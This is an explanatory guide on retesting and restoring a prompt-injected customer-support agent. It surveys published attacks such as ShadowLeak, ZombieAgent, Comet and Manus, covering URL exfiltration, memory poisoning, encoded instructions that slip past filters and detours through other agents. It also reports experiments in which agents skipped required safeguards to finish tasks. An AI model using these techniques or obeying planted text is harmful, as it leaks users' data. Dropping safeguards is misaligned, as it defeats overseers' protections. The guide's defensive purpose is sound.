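The company can calculate how many clean runs it needs from the harm it is willing to accept. If it accepts a small total chance *r* of a leak over *k* attack attempts, the success rate per attempt must be no more than about *r*/*k*. By the rule of three, it then needs about 3*k*/*r* clean runs. For smaller harms that it can tolerate occasionally, it can find the maximum success rate by dividing the number of incidents it accepts by the number of attempts. The examples below are invented.

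| What a hijacked agent could do | Attack attempts per year | What the company accepts | Highest tolerable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a bad draft that a person reviews | 100 | Five bad drafts a year on average | 5% | 59 |
| Pay a small, capped refund | 100 | One improper refund a year on average | 1% | 299 |
| Email out customer records | 10 | A 1% chance of a leak during the year | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
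| Email out customer records | 100 | A 1% chance of a leak during the year | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The same agent, running on the same model, needs 59 clean runs in one job and 30,000 in another. CAISI makes a related point about averaging success rates across different attacks. The damage from its five attack goals ranged from minor to disastrous, so a low success rate for stealing a user's files may matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email. Staff should set a separate tolerable rate for each kind of harm.

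The number of attempts is the hardest figure to estimate, because the company sees only the attacks it detects. It should count only planted tickets and assume that it missed some. It can also limit the number of attempts. If staff suspend the agent's email access when they detect the first one, an attacker may never get to make a hundred. This helps only if staff can detect failed attempts as well as successful ones.

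Some organisations prefer a fixed threshold. Cisco's researchers propose manually reviewing any model whose attack success rates for single messages and for conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models they tested exceeded that gap. Such a threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but it doesn't account for what an agent can do or who can reach it, so it can't determine whether a particular agent is safe enough to restore.

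Thirty thousand runs are also impractical for most companies. At one minute each, they would take three weeks to run one after another, and the provider might update the model before they finished. Even if every run were clean, an error in the grader or a better attacker could easily matter more than the 0.01% the test was meant to establish. The company would do better to have a person approve any email that contains customer records, which would bring the agent much closer to the first row of the table.

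## Which tests should follow a replay of the original attack?

Even 30,000 clean replays of the original ticket would test the agent against only that ticket, and the attacker can write another. The security blog mbgsec lists an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Studio agents as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)", and the part in brackets is all a clean replay shows.

The repaired support agent could pass the replay because it has become less likely to obey any planted instruction, or because it now recognises this one. A filter adjusted by staff after the incident may react to the attacker's address. A model the provider trained on the ticket may have learned to ignore similarly worded requests. With either repair, the agent could pass all 40 replay runs and still leak customer records when the next attacker phrases the request differently.

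After replaying the original attack, staff have to change it and see whether it starts working again. Suppose they keep the request for customer records but rewrite every sentence and use a new address. If the repaired agent leaks records in 11 of 40 runs, the repair probably depended on the old wording or address.

### Widening the test set

Staff can start with the recorded attack and work outward.

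| Test | For the support agent | What a successful attack shows | What clean runs leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded attack | The original ticket, word for word | The repair doesn't work | Every other ticket |
| Rewordings | The same request in other words, languages and formats | The repair depends on the wording | Versions that nobody thought to write |
| The same aim through other inputs | A request for customer records in a help page, attachment or image | The repair covers only the ticket queue | Inputs that staff forgot or that someone connects later |
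| Other aims through the same input | A ticket that seeks a refund or a new scheduled task | The repair protects only the customer records | Harmful actions that nobody listed |
| Attacks from stored state | An innocent ticket, with a misleading note already in memory | The agent acts on planted notes | Other kinds of note, and effects that appear later |
| Adaptive attacks | A tester who knows about the repair and revises the ticket after each failure | A determined attacker can get through | Attackers with more time or skill |

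The reworded attacks should include versions in other languages. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that the security firm Zenity got past the safety filters in OpenAI's Atlas browser partly because the filters caught only English-language threats. In August 2026, Zenity presented a demonstration in which hidden text on a web page led Atlas to message every contact in a user's WhatsApp account. OpenAI, which had received the findings in January, replied that prompt injection is an active area of research and that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year.

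Before relying on a reworded attack, staff should try it on the preserved copy of the unrepaired agent. If it never works there, its failure on the repaired agent may only mean that the rewording made the attack ineffective.

Staff should also look for indirect ways to carry out an action that a safeguard blocks. In another of Zenity's experiments, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did. The support agent might similarly ask the billing agent to pay a refund, so staff should check the payment log for the refund, whichever agent paid it.

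To test stored state, staff put a misleading note directly into the test agent's memory and then send an innocent ticket. They need this test even after deleting the real note, because a later attack could plant another. Yang and colleagues found that agents often store planted text they haven't obeyed, so staff should also check what each failed attack left behind and continue the test over several sessions.

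Developers will want to see the attacks that succeed so that they can improve the repair. But once they have adjusted the agent to stop an attack, its success against that attack is only weak evidence that it will stop unfamiliar ones. Staff should therefore hide some attacks in every group from the developers and use them only for the final test.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT in 2025 show that a fix can stop one attack and many rewordings of it but fail to stop the next one. The security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, the planted-email attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day.

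Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the first attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. The researchers kept revising the email, using the parts of the model's reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, until the attack worked in every repeated test. They say many variations of the final email would also have worked.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August without telling Radware, and marked it resolved on 3 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company continually improves its safeguards against prompt injection and welcomes such research. Radware said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw in the wild.

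ShadowLeak worked by adding stolen data to a web address that the agent then opened. To prevent this, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak on 18 September and reported a new attack to OpenAI eight days later.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way to send data out without requiring ChatGPT to alter an address. OpenAI's rule had blocked the method that ShadowLeak used, but this one got the data out equally well. Rewordings of the ShadowLeak email would probably not have revealed the problem, because they would have relied on the blocked method. A tester who knew about the new rule and looked for a way around it could have found the problem.

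The researchers also started attacks from ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI had tried to protect. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat after using a connector, which links it to an outside service such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's address stored in memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. Once a user had shared a malicious file, ChatGPT stored the attacker's rules and followed them before answering each later message, even in new chats. In an attack with a different aim, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history and caused ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

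Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware (2026) made the attack public on 8 January.

### Comet's incomplete fixes

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Chaikin and Sahib reported the attack on behalf of Brave, a rival browser company. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, hidden text in a comment led the agent to reveal the user's email address and a one-time password, which an attacker could use to take over the user's Perplexity account.

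Brave reported the flaw in Perplexity's Comet on 25 July 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but Brave retested Comet the following day and found the fix incomplete. A further test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw. Brave published its account on 20 August, then tested again and added an update saying that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here".

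According to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data. Brave and Perplexity may have meant different things by a fix. Perplexity could have stopped the attack that Brave reported on 25 July while leaving Comet open to similar ones. Chaikin and Sahib don't describe what Perplexity changed, so an outsider can't tell whether the fixes addressed the attack's wording, its route or the agent's permissions.

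In October, Brave disclosed a related attack that used images. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* explains that the researchers hid instructions in text too faint for a person to notice. Text recognition software extracted the words from a screenshot and passed them to the model. A tester could have tried thousands of hidden comments in web page text without finding this weakness, because the instructions came from a screenshot.

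### Manus and the attack that seemed to fail

A test can also mislead if staff record only whether the attack succeeded. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs researchers tested an agent called Manus by sending it an email with a hidden instruction through its Gmail connection. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and warned the user, so a tester might have recorded a pass.

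On closer examination, the researchers concluded that Manus had tried to follow the email's instruction and that only a security mechanism had stopped it. They then looked for a form of the instruction that the mechanism would not recognise. After several attempts, they used an unusual encoding, and Manus decoded the text, ran the code it contained, and only then warned the user.

The test used simple, harmless code. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it has since been fixed. TechRadar doesn't explain what the fix changed, so it's unclear from the article whether Manus would resist an attack in another unusual encoding.

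For the support agent, staff should record blocked attempts separately from runs in which the agent ignored the planted text. If the agent tried to email customer records in 12 of 40 runs and a filter stopped it every time, the company is depending on the filter. Staff should next test whether an attack can get past the filter, and can use the 12 transcripts to see what the filter detected.

### Fixed benchmarks and adaptive attackers

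A benchmark such as AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI used in its tests, lets the company try many attacks that it didn't write. Syed and colleagues describe another benchmark, with 1,054 cases, which its creators tried on 30 agents. One agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, followed the planted instructions in about a quarter of cases, and more often when the attack reinforced them.

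A fixed set of attacks is easy to repeat, so the company can run it after every change to the support agent or its model. If the attack success rate suddenly rises, staff know that something has gone wrong. But a low rate is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because real attackers can change their text when it fails.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

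The researchers used four existing kinds of attack, choosing for each defence what they thought most likely to work. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text will help the attack succeed. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress. Search-based attacks generate many variations, keep the promising ones and alter them again. For the fourth kind, the researchers ran an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. All four approaches involve repeatedly trying an attack, seeing how well it did and using the result to improve the next one.

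Two of the defences resemble changes that the help desk company might make to the support agent's prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to distinguish trusted text from outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

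Prompt sandwiching emphasises the user's task, but one successful attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that task. More emphasis on the task doesn't protect against this kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without these prompt-based defences.

The 95% figure probably doesn't apply directly to a company's agent. The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and some of their methods need access to the model's internal workings or its scores for possible outputs, which someone filing help-desk tickets doesn't have. The researchers also tested each defence separately, whereas a company can combine several, as Anthropic did in its browser tests of Opus 5.

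An attacker doesn't need internal access to adapt. The ShadowLeak researchers used the ordinary product and kept revising a failing email until it worked every time. The tester's strength also matters with newer models. In Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5, for example, an automated attacker did far better after longer and more varied training. A company therefore can't infer from a low benchmark score that a determined attacker would fail.

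An adaptive tester of the support agent should know how the repair works, see the agent's replies and revise the ticket after each failure. Nasr and colleagues note that security researchers normally assume an attacker knows how a system is designed. If the repair works only while it is secret, the company will have to replace it when someone figures it out.

The tester should record how long it took to find the first successful attack and how often it worked after that. The bounds for clean runs in the previous section don't apply to a tester's failed attempts, because each attempt depends on what the tester learned from the last one. A result such as "two experienced testers found no way to extract customer records in ten working days" is less precise than a percentage, but it describes the evidence better.

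### Can the agent still do its work?

The company also has to check that the repaired agent can answer customers, because an agent that refuses every request would pass all of these attack tests. A filter such as PromptGuard can block attacks but also prevent an agent from completing most of its tasks.

Staff can give 200 old tickets to the unrepaired and repaired agents and ask reviewers to rate the replies without knowing which agent wrote them. These tickets must not contain planted text. Most should be routine, and some should come from parts of the job that the repair wasn't meant to affect, such as questions about delivery times.

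The test should also include legitimate tickets that look suspicious. A customer may write "ignore my last message, the kettle works after all", or ask the company to send a copy of their own records to a new email address. Another may paste in a scam email and ask whether it is genuine. The agent has to read the email and answer the question without following the email's instructions.

Even a small rate of false alarms can cause a lot of work. If the help desk receives 1,000 tickets a day and a filter wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones, staff will have about 20 legitimate tickets to review each day. If a real attack arrives once every ten days, they will review about 200 legitimate tickets for each malicious one. They may start approving flagged tickets without reading them carefully, which could let the real attack through.

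Staff should also run some ordinary tasks with planted text present. If a customer's ticket includes an attachment with hidden instructions, the agent should ideally ignore them and still help the customer. Stopping to ask a person for help may also be acceptable, depending on how often it happens. Staff should record these two results separately rather than count both as clean runs.

Finally, the agent must be able to perform the action the attacker wants. Staff can check this by giving it a legitimate request to email an invented customer's record to an approved address in the test system. If it can't, perhaps because the email tool is broken, its failure to leak records during an attack is not evidence that it can resist prompt injection.

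### When the test differs from live service

A test system usually has less history than the live agent, which can change the results, as the MemoryDojo tests with a well-filled memory suggest. Staff should therefore test the support agent with a realistic amount of memory, and also with an empty memory if the company plans to restart it that way.

The model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, a concern Anthropic raised about Fable 5.2. Suspicion might make it more careful, or less careful if it believes its actions can't hurt anyone. Zenity's attack on Atlas used a version of this by telling the agent that it was in a test environment with invented WhatsApp users.

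Fictional but realistic names, dates and message histories make a test harder for the agent to detect without exposing real customers' data. Staff can then compare the test transcripts with live records. If live sessions usually involve 30 steps and several tools, a three-step test leaves much of the agent's work unexamined. Staff should also hide some attacks late in long sessions and include any images, attachments or languages that the live agent has to handle.

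Live conditions will still differ from the tests because the agent will meet new kinds of tickets and the provider may change the model or its filters. Clean results apply only to the versions and conditions tested, so staff should repeat the affected tests when either changes.

### When to stop testing

Adaptive testing could go on forever, because a failed attack never proves that the next one will fail. Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a summary of news coverage of ZombieAgent, predicts that the cycle of fixes and bypasses is likely to continue indefinitely. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can't be considered robust if even one adaptive attack succeeds against it, and by that standard the company might never restore the support agent.

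The company has to decide whether the harm a successful attack could do justifies the cost of further testing, but it doesn't have to show that the agent is unbreakable. Syed and colleagues argue that safeguards should depend on the consequences of failure, and warn against relying on safeguards meant for low-risk agents when an agent does a critical job. Their framework includes decision gates based on risk, though nobody has yet validated the framework empirically.

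The more harm the agent could do, the more testing a stopping rule should require, and the more independent the testers should be. The rule below is based on judgement rather than research, and a company could reasonably choose different numbers.

| The worst a hijacked agent could do | Who should test it | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Write a bad draft that a person reviews | Staff, including someone who didn't work on the repair | After two working days without a successful attack |
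| Pay a small, capped refund | Staff who didn't work on the repair | After five working days without a successful attack |
| Email out customer records | Two outside testers who work separately | After ten working days each without a successful attack |

The testing period should restart whenever a successful attack leads to another repair. If the agent still fails after two repairs, the company should stop trying to improve the agent's resistance and remove the permission that makes the attack harmful. It should set these limits before testing begins, so that it doesn't relax them under pressure to reopen the help desk.

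The published cases somewhat support testing over days instead of hours. Radware improved its ShadowLeak attack within a day of reporting it, and its ZombieAgent attack within three days. One day after Perplexity introduced its first fix for Comet, Brave found that the fix was incomplete. But Brave discovered the remaining weakness only after an earlier test had suggested the patch worked. Ten days of testing would probably catch many weak repairs, but not all.

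A second tester helps if the two look for different things. Suppose each has a 60% chance of finding a particular weakness. If their results are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time. If they have the same tools and habits, both may miss it almost 40% of the time, so the second tester adds little. The company should choose testers with different methods and keep them from sharing results until both have finished.

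Two testers' results can also give a rough idea of how many weaknesses both missed. If one tester finds six weaknesses and the other finds five, with three in common, they have found eight between them. A standard estimate of the total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, which suggests that two remain. This assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both testers tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low.

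Outside testers can be independent even when the company pays them. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned before launching the browser. The auditors demonstrated four techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. They were free to find serious problems and later to publish them. Testers with a commercial reason to find flaws can also be useful. Brave was developing its own browser agent and Radware sells security products, so a company should reproduce their attacks before accepting their claims. But neither had much incentive to overlook a weakness.

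## What access should the agent have when it returns?

Someone may still hijack an agent that has passed all of these tests, so the company should assume that an attack will eventually work when it decides what the support agent may do. If no text can make the agent email customer records to a stranger, a successful attack does much less damage, and the company needs far fewer clean runs before restoring the agent.

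Some experimental evidence supports this approach. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a program that kept rewriting its planted text, using only feedback on whether earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a filter, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Of the five defences that had looked nearly perfect against the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, held up against the rewritten ones. GPT-4o mini is an old model, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones. *AutoDojo* also found that most of the ten defences were either insecure or made the agent much less useful.

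### Rules for the model and limits on its tools

The company could add "never email customer records outside the company" to the agent's standing instructions. The model would usually comply, but the attacker's ticket would be in the same prompt and could lead it to break the rule. The company could also program its mail server to refuse any email from the agent to an address that isn't on an approved list. Like a refund cap, this limit holds whatever the ticket contains. A second model that reviews the agent's actions doesn't provide the same guarantee, because planted text could mislead it too.

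Ordinary software can enforce several kinds of limit.

| Limit | How it could work for the support agent | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | The database shows the agent only the records of the customer whose ticket is open | Misuse that customer's records |
| Allowed recipients | The mail server delivers only to the address on that customer's account | Send the customer false information |
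| Spending caps | The payment system stops at £20 per order and £200 a day | Waste £200 a day |
| Read-only tools | The agent's login can open help pages but not edit them | Misquote them |
| Blocked outbound connections | A firewall lets the agent reach only a few approved systems | Send data through an approved system, as in EchoLeak |
| Approval of specific actions | The payment system holds a larger refund until a person releases it | Mislead the person |

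These limits fail if the agent can bypass or change them. If the email tool checks recipients but the agent can also run code and read the mail password, it can send email without the tool. The list of allowed recipients must also be stored somewhere the agent can't write. The attack in March worked partly because the agent looked up "approved destinations" in its own notes.

A login alone doesn't limit the agent enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The support agent, for example, leaked the records using its own valid logins.

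### The Rule of Two

Willison blamed EchoLeak on a combination he had named in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The trifecta covers only data theft, but an attacker may also want the agent to pay a refund or delete a file.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these other harms too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session:

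- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work only under the supervision of a person or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an agent that manages someone's inbox. Its developer could let it read only email from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require a person to check any message to a recipient who isn't already trusted. The support agent had all three properties and worked without supervision.

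Willison, in *Prompt injection* (2025), called the rule the best practical advice available but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without the second property shouldn't be able to access any system that matters. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the second property very broad. A developer who takes that property to mean only private data could give an agent too much access.

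The security blog mbgsec, in its comments on the *Agents Rule of Two*, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. It has to for an agent with memory. Otherwise, the agent could read a ticket and save a note in one session, then load the note in a later session that has access to records and email but reads no tickets. Each session would have only two of the properties, but the attack could still work. Xie and colleagues found that attacks often still worked after they started new sessions. The company should treat any note written after the agent read a ticket as untrusted input.

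### CaMeL: planning before reading the ticket

A more ambitious approach is to redesign the agent so that untrusted text can't determine its actions. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a design, CaMeL, which builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose an employee asks the agent to email the customer in ticket 812 a summary of their order.

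1. The planning model reads the employee's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds the order number, looks up the order, summarises it and emails the summary to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the order number, the interpreter gives the ticket to a second model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
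4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. It also keeps track of which values went into making others, such as the order record behind the summary.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short piece of code that checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

If the ticket contains planted text asking for every customer's records, the second model might obey, but it can only return a wrong value. The program has no step that exports the database, and the ticket can't add one. If the second model returned another customer's order number, the program would look up the wrong order, but a policy that only lets people receive their own orders would block the email.

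According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's security claim is that the agent follows a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, and the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't create a new one. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the summary is true, and it assumes that the employee's request is trustworthy.

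Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching on the AgentDojo benchmark, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks, but doesn't give the rate for the same agent without CaMeL, so the figure doesn't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused. The paper also notes that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that someone has to write and maintain a policy for each tool.

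CaMeL is less effective against false data than against planted instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that pass off an attacker's data as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the best agent defences, but the false-data attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. CaMeL reduced the false-data attacks but didn't stop them.

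### Two extensions of CaMeL from 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. They asked a group of three agents running GPT-5.2 to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator included its summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

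The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so that only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks under multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The support agent's company has a similar problem, because its billing agent copied the poisoned summary into its own memory.

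Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the planning model's program before any of it runs, so a rejected program leaves nothing to undo. It converts the program into a map of the steps the agent could take, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule, such as "no refund before a person approves it". If it finds one, it returns the path to the planning model, which can write a new program. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

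These designs don't fit the support agent well because its usual task is "deal with this ticket", and the ticket determines what it needs to do. In the AutoDojo tests, attacks succeeded much more often when users let the content determine the action. The company could write the possible branches in advance: answer a question, replace an item, pay a refund or pass the ticket to a person. An attacker might still trick the agent into choosing a refund, so the company would also need a spending cap.

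A company in the middle of an incident probably won't have time to rebuild its agent around CaMeL. It could use a simpler version of the idea, in which a model without tools reads each ticket and fills in a form with an order number and a type of request. Ordinary software would then decide which actions to allow.

### A permission plan for the support agent

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends responding to agent misuse by disabling the agent's tools or making them read-only, and by requiring approval for high-impact actions. The plan below applies this to the support agent. The amounts are invented, and "returns at once" means from the first day of service.

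| Permission | Status | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets and help pages | Returns at once | Read-only login |
| Draft replies | Returns at once | Drafts stay in the help desk system |
| Look up orders | Returns with limits | Only the orders of the customer who filed the ticket |
| Send routine replies | Returns with limits | Only to the address on that customer's account, without order records, attachments, links or images |
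| Pay refunds of up to £20 | Returns with limits | To the original payment method, once per order, £200 a day in total |
| Save notes | Returns with limits | Software files each note under one customer and loads it only for that customer |
| Contact the billing agent | Returns with limits | A form with fixed fields and no free text |
| Pay larger refunds | Needs approval | The payment system holds the refund |
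| Email customers their own records | Needs approval | The mail server holds the message |
| Change a customer's email or delivery address | Needs approval | The database holds the change |
| Export records in bulk | Does not return | The agent's login can't run the export |
| Email any other address | Does not return | The mail server refuses |
| Create scheduled tasks | Does not return | The agent's login can't create them |

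If the attacker filed the March ticket again, the agent might still obey it. But the agent could look up only the attacker's own orders, and the mail server would refuse to send them to an outside address. Software would file any misleading note under the attacker's account, where it couldn't affect other customers. The company would also have to stop the weekly program that summarises notes from different customers together.

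The software has to identify the customer from the account that filed the ticket, not from anything written in the ticket. If customers can file tickets by ordinary email, an attacker may be able to forge the sender's address. In that case, the company should require a login before the agent looks up any orders.

Address changes need approval because two permitted actions can be dangerous together. An attacker could get the agent to change the email address on someone's account and then ask it to send a reply there. The mail server would deliver the reply because the new address would match the account.

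The small refunds don't strictly satisfy the Rule of Two, because the agent reads untrusted tickets, sees private data and can pay out money without supervision. The company could reasonably make this exception because it knows it would lose at most £1,400 if nobody noticed an attack for a week. It couldn't so easily calculate a maximum loss for emailing customer records.

### Testing the limits directly

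Staff can test a limit by using the agent's own login to make the forbidden request themselves, then confirming that the software refuses it. The test doesn't involve the model, so staff don't need to trick it, and each rule needs only a few tests.

| Direct request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Email a test address that isn't on the account | The server refuses, and nothing arrives |
| Email the address on the account | The message arrives |
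| Refund £20.00, then £20.01 on another order | The system pays the first and holds the second |
| Refund £20 on each of 11 orders in one day | The system pays ten and refuses the eleventh |
| Look up another customer's order | The database refuses |
| Approve a £35 refund, then change it to £36 | The system asks for a new approval |
| Request a £35 refund while the approval system is off | The system holds the refund |

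Staff should check the receiving mailbox or the payment record as well as the error message, because a tool could report a refusal after it has already acted. They should also try every other route to the same result, such as asking the billing agent for a £500 refund. They should take the list of routes from the system's settings and repeat the tests whenever someone adds a tool.

Ma, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind AutoDojo, tested their own safeguards this way in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026). They ran 448 scripted cases involving files, uploads, databases and payments, with no model choosing the steps. In one payment case, changing a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, even though 21 was within the permitted limit.

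In 112 of the final actions, the agent's authority was no longer valid, for example because someone had revoked it or it had expired. The version of the software that relied on authority from the start of the session refused none of these actions, while the version that checked again just before each action refused all 112. A payment system therefore has to check that an employee hasn't withdrawn approval for a refund just before paying it.

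### Approval fatigue

Software can make the agent wait for a person's approval, but the person may still approve a request without reading it carefully. Meta acknowledges that a design that satisfies the Rule of Two can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Tallam and Miller warn of the same problem and propose three tiers of checks. Reading public data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment might need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or external actions would need stronger approval. They haven't tested the proposal, but asking people to approve fewer actions should give them more time to review each one.

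If the help desk sends 1,000 replies a day and a person spends one minute checking each, the checks will take almost 17 hours. If only 50 actions a day need approval, a person could spend two minutes on each and finish in less than two hours. The plan therefore lets the agent send routine replies without approval, although some could be wrong.

The approval screen should show the exact action, such as "email Ms Shah's order history to this address", and its software should take the details from the held request. If the agent writes its own explanation, planted text could influence what the reviewer reads. The company can also mix in occasional test requests that reviewers should reject. If reviewers approve many of them, the company shouldn't rely on approval to stop real attacks.

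Attackers can also do harm with actions that need no approval. Tallam and Miller note that an agent with permission to send email can leak data in a plausible message. Under the permission plan, a hijacked agent could still tell a customer that their warranty has expired, or use up the day's refund budget so that genuine customers have to wait. Staff can reduce these harms by checking a sample of replies and watching for unusual numbers of refunds.

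### When a safeguard stops working

Even without planted text, an agent may also drop a safeguard that has failed so that it can finish its task. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma and colleagues tested seven models on 12 tasks that required a safeguard before the main action, such as backing up a file before editing it. They made a service fail at random in some runs and made the safeguard itself fail in others. An attacker might cause such a failure by overloading a service that the agent shares with other programs.

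After a failure, agents went ahead without the safeguard in 9 of 247 runs with random faults (3.6%) and 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults (16.5%). They still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so checking only the finished work would have missed most of the problems. The agents also left out required protection in 84 of 251 runs where nothing failed.

The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a failure, but in 25 of 36 such runs it had worked without protection from the start. Several of the models were one or two years old, but the results are still a reason not to rely on an agent to follow a safety procedure that nothing enforces. In a follow-up experiment, agents continued without protection in 68 runs even after they received a trustworthy message that the check had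 failed.

The researchers then added software that blocked the main action unless the protection was in place. They ran 864 tests, 576 with this software and 288 without it. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the runs without it. A correctly built block should produce this result, which applies only to the tools that the software controls.

When safeguards failed, agents completed more tasks if the software explained what was missing and how to proceed safely, instead of only blocking the action. With the explanation, an agent running GPT-4o mini completed 21 of 33 tasks, up from 9 of 35, and one running DeepSeek Flash completed 35 of 35, up from 28 of 36. If the approval system goes down, the support agent's payment system should therefore hold the refund and tell the agent to pass the ticket to a person. Otherwise, the agent might ask the billing agent to pay the refund.

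## Who decides, and how should service resume?

Once the support agent is clean, tested and working under tighter limits, someone still has to decide whether to return it to service. Official and industry guidance calls for verifying the repair, restoring service gradually and getting approval, but leaves organisations to decide how much evidence is enough.

### What the guidance requires

In their recommendations for the US standards agency NIST, Nelson and colleagues call for verifying a restored system and using criteria to decide when to declare recovery over, but they leave each organisation to set those criteria. They also tell responders to confirm with the system's owner that it is working normally, and to monitor it afterwards.

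An older NIST guide, *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), gives more detail. It describes recovery as a gradient and recommends dividing it into stages, each with clear exit criteria. In its fictional example, an attacker uses stolen credentials to take customers' personal data. Before the rebuilt servers return to service, the recovery team, incident responders and outside experts confirm that the original weaknesses are gone. Staff check that the servers work and meet the security team's requirements, then get approval to reconnect them. The business owners run their own tests before the public can use the system.

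The team in the example ends recovery when the data is back in a known-good state, the exploited vulnerabilities are fixed and the attacker is gone. The help desk company can't fully meet the second condition, because its model may still obey a planted ticket. It needs a condition it can meet, such as "a hijacked agent can't email customer records to a stranger".

Bartock and colleagues accept that full recovery is often impractical. If an organisation can't tell which stored system images an attacker compromised, for example, it might end the recovery once it has automatic controls that will detect the affected ones later. The company could make a similar argument for restoring an agent with a weakness that nobody can remove, provided it has tested the controls.

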